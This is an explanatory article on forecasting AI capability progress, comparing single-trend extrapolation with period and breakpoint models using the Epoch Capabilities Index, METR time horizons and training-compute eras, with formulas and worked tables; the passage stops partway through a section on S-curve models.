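# Trend extrapolation and period-based models in forecasting AI capability progress

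## What is being forecast, and the two ways of doing it

In AI forecasting, trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to the scores of past models and extending it to predict how capable the best models will be in, for example, two years. A forecaster can treat the whole record as one steady process and extend a single growth curve, or split the record into periods with different rates of progress and extend only the latest period's trend.

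Either way, the forecaster needs a measure that stays usable for years, and an ordinary benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule) does not. Weak models all score near 0% and strong models all score near 100%, so the benchmark only distinguishes models that score in between. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Two measures avoid this problem. One combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and the other is based on how long tasks take people.

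### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's benchmark results into one number, using a pool of 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. The paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses a statistical model similar to item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch infers each model's capability from its benchmark scores, many of which are missing because not every model has been run on every benchmark. Where different models have been run on the same benchmarks, their scores make it possible to work out which benchmarks are hard and which models are strong.

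Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links the two:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how fast the score climbs around that point. Epoch's example compares WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model must gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

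Epoch uses a Bayesian model to estimate all three unknown quantities together. An AI model qualifies if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Epoch reports the range of plausible capabilities for each AI model as an average and a 90% interval. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so it does not force estimated capabilities to rise over time.

The raw scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch rescales it to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) a score of 150. A model that scores 160 is therefore above GPT-5 by half the distance between those two models. The fit covers all models jointly, so new data can slightly change an old model's score, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

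### The 50% time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in units of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds at most. For example, picking out which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds. A mid-length task, writing a program that converts data from one format to another by inferring the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. The longest tasks take about 30 hours.

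The first step is to time people. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length, with researchers' estimates filling in where no such attempt existed. Next, each AI model attempts every task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure against a threshold set at human performance. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

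chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

In this formula, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR (2026) repeated the exercise with 228 tasks and estimated horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729) for Claude Opus 4.5.

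The time horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the time an AI system can work unattended. The systems usually finish much faster than a person would. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is close to its horizon under an earlier estimate. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

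By May 2026 the suite was almost too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones.

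### Why one scale is logarithmic and the other is not

Forecasters plot time horizons on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the horizon by the same factor, and plot ECI on a linear one. They do this because the two formulas above have the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon in METR's formula where capability C is in Epoch's. An ECI score therefore corresponds to log h, so taking the logarithm of ECI as well would apply the same transformation twice. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon.

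The logarithm also turns exponential growth into a straight line, which is easy to fit and extend. If log h rises by a constant amount each year, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than either a straight line through the raw horizons or a hyperbola.

If every horizon is too high or too low by the same factor, the whole trend line moves up or down but its slope doesn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. Forecasters can therefore trust the growth rate more than the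 horizon of any one model.

Equal steps on the logarithmic axis are still only approximately equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems how the time a task takes humans converts into difficulty for AI. The curve is mostly close to a straight line but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length. Even if models improved at a perfectly steady pace, their horizons would seem to grow faster in that range.

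### The frontier series

Developers release many models that are deliberately small and cheap, so a curve fitted to all models would reflect product strategy as well as progress. Forecasters therefore usually keep only the frontier models, those that scored higher on the chosen measure than every earlier model. In Epoch AI's data from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to August 2026, only 18 of well over a hundred models set a new record. Their scores rise from 126.2 for GPT-4 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

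Some of those records were set by small margins. GPT-5 Pro counts as a frontier model because it scored 150.3, with an interval from 148.9 to 152.5, against GPT-5's 150.0. A slightly different set of benchmarks could have dropped it from the series. The series is also a small sample, with eighteen points, and everything that follows about trends and breaks relies on samples of about that size.

### What changed with reasoning models

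Thirteen of the 18 are reasoning models, which are language models that developers train to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers trained earlier language models mainly to predict the next word in a large body of text, then gave them some training on human examples and preferences. These earlier models could reason in writing if a user asked, but developers had not trained them heavily to do it well.

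The new method was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, a program checks each result, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Over many rounds, the model learns habits such as trying a second approach or rechecking a step. It also uses far more computation on each answer than earlier models did, so capability now depends on how long a model reasons as well as how it was trained.

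Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek give a sense of the size of the effect. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, and the company released them less than a month apart. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7. The 6.6-point difference is about as much as the top score among non-reasoning models rose in a year.

Tests without written reasoning point in the same direction. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought ("CoT"). GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, reached 50% reliability only on questions that take people about three minutes. The questions came from 43 benchmarks across many fields, so this figure is not directly comparable with METR's horizons of several hours on software tasks. But the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain such a large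 gap.

Epoch AI found that growth in its index sped up during 2024, around the time these methods spread. This is the main reason people propose splitting the record into periods.

### A single trend and a period model

A single trend is one growth curve with constant parameters, fitted to the whole series. On a suitable scale it is a straight line:

y = a + bt

Here y is the ECI score or the logarithm of the horizon, t is time, a is the level and b is the rate of progress. A period model lets a, b or both differ between stretches of time or kinds of system. The simplest version has one line before a break date and another after it. If only a changes, the series jumps to a new level and then continues at its old rate, so the forecast rises by a fixed amount. If b changes, the gap between the old forecast and the new one widens every year.

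Three of Epoch's scores give a rough illustration: GPT-4 at 126.2 in March 2023, o1-mini at 136.6 in September 2024, and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in June 2026. A line from the first to the last rises 11.2 points a year. Splitting the record at o1-mini gives about 7 points a year before it and 14.9 after.

| Procedure | Points a year | Projected score, June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| One line from March 2023 | 11.2 | 185 |
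| Line from September 2024 only | 14.9 | 192 |

By Epoch's rough conversion, the seven-point difference is about one and a half doublings of the time horizon. The single line reaches 192 about eight months later than the steeper one.

Fitting the trend properly, using every point, narrows the gap between the two forecasts here. An ordinary least-squares line through all 18 frontier scores rises 13.6 points a year, and Epoch's own line through the 13 reasoning models rises 14, so their projections for June 2028 are only about two points apart. The slopes are similar because recent models supply most of the data for the single line. That line fits the early data badly, since it would put GPT-4 at 117, nine points below its estimated score. A record that went further back would give the slower years more weight and widen the gap again.

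A single trend uses all the data to estimate only two numbers, so a few lucky or unlucky releases don't swing the forecast. But the forecaster has to assume that nothing important changed during the period. If something did, the fitted rate averages the old pace and the new one, and may not match either.

A period model can follow such a change, but it needs more data. With one break, it has five numbers to estimate: two levels, two rates and the break date. The forecast then depends only on data from the last period, which in Epoch's case means projecting two years ahead from 21 months of reasoning models. Kwa and colleagues faced this problem early in their project. They began with models from 2023 and 2024, and found that dropping the 2023 models roughly halved the estimated doubling time. They judged that no extrapolation from so short a record would be robust, so they built a set of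 very short tasks to measure models back to 2019.

Progress might also have sped up gradually. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than the single breakpoint its paper used. There is a theoretical argument that time horizons must eventually grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, because a system that could do everything people can do could handle tasks of any length and so would have an infinite horizon. METR calls this a good argument but notes that there is little data on how sharply the curve would bend, and that changing this one parameter can move the projected arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

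## Fitting a single trend and choosing the years it covers

To fit a single trend to METR's time horizons, a forecaster takes the base-2 logarithm of each frontier model's horizon and plots it against the model's release date. On this scale, going up by one unit means one doubling. The forecaster then finds the straight line that keeps the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible, a method known as ordinary least squares:

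log₂(horizon) = a + bt

If t is in days, the slope b is the number of doublings per day. Two short formulas convert it into the numbers people usually quote:

doubling time in days = 1 / b

growth factor per year = 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

Six record-setting models from the estimates that METR published in January 2026 are enough for an example.

| Model | Release date | Horizon (minutes) | log₂(horizon) |
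|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4, November version | 6 November 2023 | 3.6 | 1.85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 8.32 |

The least-squares line through these points rises by 0.0073 doublings a day. The doubling time is therefore 1/0.0073, or 137 days, and the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(365/137), or about 6.3, each year.

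An S-shaped (logistic) curve suits a process that eventually levels off, but its early part looks like an exponential. METR has seen no sign of the growth slowing, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of where the curve flattens.

### METR's historical trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to frontier models from 2019 to 2025 in a revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the time horizon. The models' 50% horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, with a fitted doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months. They also fitted a trend to 80% horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. These were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

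The 95% interval for the seven-month doubling time runs from 166 to 240 days. To calculate it, Kwa and colleagues drew a random sample of task families (groups of similar tasks), then of tasks within those families, then of attempts at each task. They recalculated every model's horizon from the sample and refitted the line. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the doubling times.

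This interval shows how far the answer might move with a different set of tasks. The models and the years stay the same in every round, so the interval leaves out any uncertainty about which years to include.

### How the window changes the doubling time

That uncertainty is large. In January 2026 METR fitted the same kind of line to three windows, all ending with Claude Opus 4.5:

| Fitting window | Doubling time | Growth per year |
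|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days (interval 107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times |

The longest window uses estimates from an older task set for models before 2023, and METR gives no interval for the shortest window. Using the older tasks for all models gives the same pattern, with doubling times of 196, 165 and 109 days from the longest window to the shortest. The 109-day estimate, from the window starting in 2024, is well below METR's interval of 162 to 223 days for the whole record on those tasks. METR's tracker has since added models up to Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026, but its text gives no new doubling times.

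The average doubling time up to Claude Opus 4.5 is shorter when measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from GPT-4. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes 986 days later. That is 6.5 doublings, or one every 151 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 2.4 times in 273 days, or once every 113 days.

Starting the trend at the November 2023 version of GPT-4 gives a doubling time of 116 days. This version's horizon was almost the same as the original's, so the later start leaves out eight months in which the record barely rose. A forecaster could defend either version as the starting point, and the choice changes the doubling time by about a quarter.

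A forecaster who fits a line only to AI models from 2024 onwards is using a period model. The starting date acts as a break date, and by leaving out earlier models the forecaster assumes that their rate of progress no longer applies. Because the result is one straight line, it can look like a single trend, and the forecaster may never have to show that a break happened. If the forecaster tried several starting dates and chose one because of the result, the date is also an extra fitted parameter, and an uncertainty interval that ignores this choice will be too narrow.

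### The pull of the first and last models

In a least-squares fit, models near either end of the window affect the slope most. The formula for the slope shows why:

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)yᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here yᵢ is the logarithm of a model's horizon, tᵢ is its release date and t̄ is the average release date. Each model is weighted in the slope by how far its release date is from the average, which statisticians call leverage. In the six-model example, the average date is in late October 2024. GPT-4 was released 596 days before it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 117 days after, so an error in GPT-4's horizon changes the slope about five times as much as an equal error in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

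A shorter window makes this worse because the sum in the denominator shrinks. The next table shows the doubling times when Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is moved to either end of METR's interval and the other horizons stay fixed.

| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Fit to all six models | Fit to the four models from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 minutes | 146 days | 192 days |
| 320 minutes | 137 days | 120 days |
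| 729 minutes | 126 days | 81 days |

The doubling time changes by 20 days between the two extremes when the fit includes all six models, and by 111 days when it includes only the 2025 models. The example somewhat overstates the danger, because every model takes the same tasks and an unusually easy set would raise all their horizons together. Still, the shorter fit is several times more sensitive to its last point.

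That last point is also the hardest to measure, because few tasks are long enough to test the best models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an error that made each model's curve of success against task length slightly too shallow. The error tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made the trend too steep. The March 2026 correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and the January doubling times predate it. In the example above, cutting Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% lengthens the six-model doubling time from 137 to 140 days and the four-model one from 120 to 138, which removes almost all of the apparent speed-up.

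The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was even more fragile. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes using all tasks, and at 7 hours 11 minutes using only tasks METR had never made public. The gap came almost entirely from a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. METR suspects the gap is noise from the small number of tasks, and Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public ones.

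The horizon estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR counted all of one model's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The improved results lowered the estimate because the occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve and pushing its 50% point towards longer tasks.

Errors in the human times can also bend the trend if they differ between short and long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. METR acknowledges in *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that if those estimates are systematically too high or too low, the apparent acceleration in 2025 could be wrong by some amount. Random errors also matter, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates. METR's rough adjustment for this lowers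 Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40% but has little effect on models before Claude Opus 4.5.

Kwa and colleagues had earlier found a bias of the kind that METR worries about. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they found a doubling time of about 70 days for models from late 2023 through 2024, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They traced part of the gap to human time estimates that were too low for the easiest problems. These low estimates made the weaker models' horizons too short, so progress to the stronger models looked faster than it was.

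A trend fitted over a long period can tolerate large errors in its earliest measurements. METR argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2, the oldest model in its series, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. Even a line drawn straight from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, which puts as much weight as possible on the two ends, gives a doubling time of 163 days with the half-second horizon and 196 days with the three-second one. A least-squares fit spreads the weight over more models, so the error matters less. Over the shorter window from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the same sixfold error would be larger than all the measured growth.

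### Outliers and the choice of models

An outlier near the middle of the window mostly moves the fitted line up or down, but one near the end also changes its slope. In the data from Kwa and colleagues, o3 was the newest frontier model and was unusually far above the long-run trend. A gap this large would be very unlikely if o3 followed the trend (p = 0.006). Kwa and colleagues took this as a hint that growth was faster in 2024 and early 2025. Dropping o3 as an outlier would have removed some of the best evidence of faster growth, but starting a new trend from it would have relied heavily on one model. A forecaster can fit the line with and without such a model and report both slopes.

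Including near-frontier models usually changes the trend little. Claude Opus 4 had a horizon of 101 minutes in May 2025, just below the 121-minute record o3 had set a month earlier. Adding it to the six-model example changes the doubling time from 137 days to 138. METR left some models out of its January update because they were far from the frontier at release and so were unlikely to change the estimated trend. Adding several small, cheap models late in the period would matter more, because they would pull the line down and make progress at the frontier look slower.

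Using only frontier models introduces a bias. A model is more likely to set a record when measurement error raises its score, so records include more overestimates than underestimates. If this inflated scores by about the same amount throughout, the line would be slightly too high but its slope would be right. But recent measurements are noisier, and developers now release competing models more often, which creates more chances for a lucky score to set a record. Both could make the fitted trend too steep.

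The frontier also depends on which models have been measured. METR warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and its tracker lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the models without an estimate. Omitting a model that would have set a record can change the slope as much as measuring one badly, especially near the end of a short window.

### Many years or few

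One reason to fit a trend over a long window is that the measurements are noisy. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* points out that METR's data show a clear trend over several years but not over shorter periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was obviously more capable, yet the intervals around their horizons overlap substantially. If the measurements can barely separate two models that far apart, a slope fitted to about a year of releases deserves little confidence. Kwa and colleagues gave little weight to their 2024 to 2025 trend because it was based on only seven frontier models.

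A long window also leaves less room for picking a convenient start. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, as with the time horizon, the estimated rate of recent progress depends heavily on the starting model. *Over eight months of progress in two* compares growth in the index before and after a chosen model, ending with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the dividing point, the recent rate is 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times the earlier rate. With Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, the estimated recent rate more than doubles to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times the earlier rate.

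*WeirdML time horizons* estimated horizons on a separate machine-learning benchmark and found that a single curve closely fitted the results from June 2023 to February 2026, with a doubling time of about five months. It used a language model's estimates of how long the tasks take people instead of measured times, so the exact rate is uncertain. The data start in 2023, so they cannot show whether the rate was slower before then.

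Supporters of a short window argue that a forecaster needs to know how fast AI is improving now, and that data from 2019 may be of little use for estimating this. The oldest models' scores depend on METR's shortest tasks, which consist of a single step and take people 30 seconds at most, while the newest models' scores depend on projects that take hours and require planning and fixing mistakes. Fitting one line to all the models assumes that the same process drives progress on both kinds of task.

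The long-run trend has also looked slow in practice. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a METR employee's forecasts for the end of 2026, made when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month, the forecasts already seemed much too conservative to the employee.

The later measurements mostly support this, though the first was ambiguous. On the long-run trend, which doubles every 196.5 days, the record would have been just under 7 hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. METR estimated almost 12 hours using all tasks, but its estimate using only private tasks was close to the trend. Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026, when the trend implied less than 9 hours. METR's warning about estimates above 16 hours came with its result for an early version of this model.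 A result near that limit is hard to explain with a doubling time of 196.5 days.

### The doubling time of training compute

*AI and Compute*, published in 2018 by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, fitted an exponential to the amount of computation that developers used to train AI systems. According to Kwa and colleagues, this amount doubled about every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, which is growth of more than 11 times a year.

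Later estimates put growth at a much slower rate. Kwa and colleagues estimate that training compute doubles every 6 to 10 months, which means it grows by a factor of about 2.3 to 4 each year. They also report that training compute for the most impressive language models grew at least 10,000-fold in the six years after GPT-2. A doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied it by more than two million over the same period.

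Some of the difference may come from which AI systems the researchers counted rather than from a slowdown, because compute can grow at a different rate in the largest training runs than in a broader set of systems. The 2018 trend covered a little over five years and about 18 doublings, a longer record than anyone has for reasoning models. The long record made the estimate of past growth more reliable, but it did not guarantee that developers would keep increasing compute at the same rate.

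## Dividing AI progress into periods

The 3.4-month doubling time for training compute that OpenAI published in 2018 may have come from fitting one line to two different groups of AI systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. Fitting one line to all 31 systems from September 2012 to December 2017 gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. Seven of the 31 used far more compute than other systems of their time, and all seven were released in the last 27 months of that period, which made the line steeper. Without them, the doubling time was 4.5 months, close to the 4.2 months for comparable systems released after 2017.

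On this account, compute for ordinary systems never slowed down. Fitting a single line to all systems had made the arrival of a new group that used more compute look like faster growth. Dividing the record can prevent such mistakes, but each way of dividing it, whether by named era, by a bend in one line, by kind of system or by underlying technology, involves its own assumption about what happens after the latest period begins.

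### Named eras

Sevilla and colleagues gave each era its own straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log₁₀(compute) = aₖ + bₖt

Here k is the era, aₖ is its level and bₖ is its growth rate. A model with three eras has eight numbers: three levels, three growth rates and two boundary dates.

| Era | Systems | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre Deep Learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) |
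| Deep Learning, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) |
| Large-Scale, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) |

Before 2010, training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Growth sped up as researchers adopted deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Many accounts date deep learning from 2012, when the network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 because researchers were already training large models on graphics chips by then. Starting in 2012 instead changes the doubling time for training compute only from 5.6 to 5.7 months.

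The Large-Scale Era begins with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that large companies broke the old trend by spending far more than anyone had before. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, may have cost $35 million to train. These companies' biggest systems used roughly 100 times the compute expected from the existing trend. Compute for smaller systems kept growing at the old rate, so the Large-Scale Era runs alongside the Deep Learning Era.

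A date can't separate two eras that overlap, so this model needs a ninth number, a threshold for what counts as large. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large systems by eye, then found a threshold that reproduced their choice. It was 0.76 standard deviations above the average compute, on a logarithmic scale, of systems published within two years. Lowering it to 0.54 raised the number of large systems from 20 to 32 but lengthened their doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the growth rate is not very sensitive to the threshold. But any threshold would produce a group of large systems, whether or not they followed a trend of their own.

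To forecast from named eras, a forecaster extends the latest era's trend until another era begins. In this case, the forecast would have been far too low. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in training in 2020. If compute had kept doubling every 9.9 months, the latest era's rate, the largest system at the end of 2023 would have used about 6 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10²⁵, more than eight times as much. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at the Deep Learning Era's rate gives almost exactly that figure. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the slower growth of large systems might be noise.

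*Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the paper, described the three eras as one of the paper's "more speculative contributions", and Epoch's later analyses dropped the third era. In 2024 Epoch repeated the work with about three times as many compute estimates. This time it fitted frontier systems as one series, defining them as systems whose training runs were among the ten largest at release. Growth in their training compute slowed around 2018 to 4.2 times a year. For all notable systems since 2010, no model with a break in the trend fit reliably better than a single exponential in which compute grew 4.1 times a year.

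Epoch AI later fitted one line to 428 notable systems since 2010 and found growth of 4.7 times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020. The change around 2010 has held up better, and Epoch still described it as marked in the 2024 analysis, but also raised the possibility that growth had accelerated smoothly over the whole record.

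### One line with a bend

A bend needs fewer numbers than two separate eras, because its two parts have to meet:

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here τ is the break date. Before it, max(0, t − τ) is zero and the line rises at rate b. After it, the term equals the time since the break, so the rate becomes b + c. The forecaster has to estimate four numbers (a, b, c and τ), one fewer than for two unconnected lines.

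Epoch AI found a bend of this kind in its capabilities index, which rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. In the equation, b is therefore about 8 and c about 7, so two years after the bend the frontier was about 14 points above the old line. The index data went back to December 2021, and Epoch warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are highly uncertain. This matters because those early scores help to set the slower rate. Epoch AI also found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

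A forecaster who uses a bend assumes that growth continues at the new rate indefinitely. The equation also rules out a sudden jump at the break, which can change the slope. Epoch's 2024 analysis of frontier compute included both versions, with and without two exceptional 2017 systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The table gives the growth rate after the break.

| Model | With the two AlphaGo systems | Without them |
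|---|---|---|
| One line with a bend | 3.3 times a year | 4.2 times a year |
| Two lines with a jump allowed | 4.4 times a year | 4.8 times a year |

The AlphaGo systems used far more compute than most others of their time, so they raise the fitted line just before the break. If the line is continuous, its last segment has to start from that raised level, which makes it flatter. If two separate lines are fitted, the second can start lower. Over five years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies compute by about 400, and growth of 4.4 times a year multiplies it by about 1,600.

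Epoch compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The model with a jump did better when the data included the AlphaGo systems, and the model with a bend did slightly better when it didn't. Epoch preferred to leave these systems out because most of their training compute went into simulating games. It cautioned that the growth rate depends on both the choice of model and whether the AlphaGo systems are included.

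### Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models

Both eras and bends assign models to periods mainly by date. This is awkward when developers release old and new kinds of system in the same months, as they did after the first reasoning models. A forecaster can instead give each kind its own line:

y = a + bt + R(d + ct)

R is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for any other. The equation has four numbers to estimate and no break date. The difference between the two lines' rates is c. If t counts years from the release of o1-mini, d is the gap between the lines on that day.

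Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used this form, which predicted later results best on three of the four measures the paper considered. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI found that the frontier of its index had risen 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 among non-reasoning models.

Its classification rule treats every model up to and including GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning, with seven exceptions: o1-preview, o1-mini, o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every model after GPT-4.5 counts as reasoning. The two series overlap for five and a half months, and each has its own list of records, so GPT-4.5 set a record among non-reasoning models despite scoring five points below o1, which was already two months old.

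This overlap raises the slower rate considerably. Five of the ten non-reasoning records came out after o1-mini. A line fitted to the five earlier records rises 2.3 points a year, while a line fitted to all ten rises 6.4. If Epoch had ended the non-reasoning series when reasoning models appeared, the gap between the two rates would have been about 12 points a year instead of about 8.

The estimate is also sensitive to its first point. Leaving out GPT-4, from March 2023, raises the non-reasoning rate from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year. The record among these models barely moved between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, almost a year later, and then rose by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5, so the 6.4-point rate averages a nearly flat year and a fast one. The reasoning models' pace is about a third faster than 10.8 points a year. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1, so measurement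 error may explain part of the flat year.

Errors in classifying later models matter less. Moonshot's first Kimi K2, from July 2025, was not a reasoning model (Kimi K2 Thinking followed four months later), but the rule classifies it as one. Adding it to the non-reasoning series would raise that series' rate only to 7.0 points a year.

Epoch acknowledges in its April report that the division is not perfectly clean, because reasoning models brought several related changes within the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computation on each answer. The two lines separate models from before and after all of these changes, so a forecaster can't use them to determine which change mattered.

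Once reasoning models hold every record, a forecast of the frontier depends only on their trend line. The forecaster assumes that this line will keep rising at 14 points a year until a new kind of system requires a separate one. Epoch's dashboard still showed that rate in November 2026.

### Telling a jump from a faster rate

Epoch's two lines show the jump and the change of rate separately. On 12 September 2024, when o1-mini came out, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points. By the end of February 2025 the gap had grown to 8.3 points, because the reasoning line was rising faster.

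Extending the non-reasoning line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, while the reasoning line reaches 162. The initial jump accounts for 4.7 of those 18 points, and faster growth accounts for the rest. If reasoning had added only the jump and growth had stayed at 6.4 points a year, the frontier would have been at about 148, whereas Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

Forecasters can err in either direction if they confuse a one-off jump with a lasting acceleration. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024 and o1-mini scored 136.6 twelve weeks later, a rate of 29 points a year. Most of that gain was a one-off jump. Extending the rate for two years would add 58 points, compared with 28 at the pace reasoning models later showed. Forecasters who instead mistake a lasting acceleration for a jump will expect the old rate to return, and their forecasts will fall further below actual progress every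 year.

A straight line fitted across a jump also turns part of it into slope. If the data are evenly spaced and the jump comes in the middle of the window, the false addition to the yearly rate is:

extra slope = 1.5 × jump / length of window in years

A 4.7-point jump in the middle of a four-year window makes the fitted trend line about 1.8 points a year too steep. The error shrinks as the window gets longer, but in a short window a single improvement can look like the start of a new period.

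### S-curves for each technology

A new technology might also raise capability quickly for a few years and then run out of improvements. While its contribution was growing, it would look like a faster rate, and afterwards the whole episode would amount to a level jump. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, built a model of METR's time horizons on this idea. They gave one S-curve to the base model, which covers what a language model can do without trained reasoning, and another to reasoning:

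h = γ₁ · B(t) · [1 + γ₂ · R · S(t)]

B(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(δ₁t + δ₂)))

S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₁t + θ₂)))

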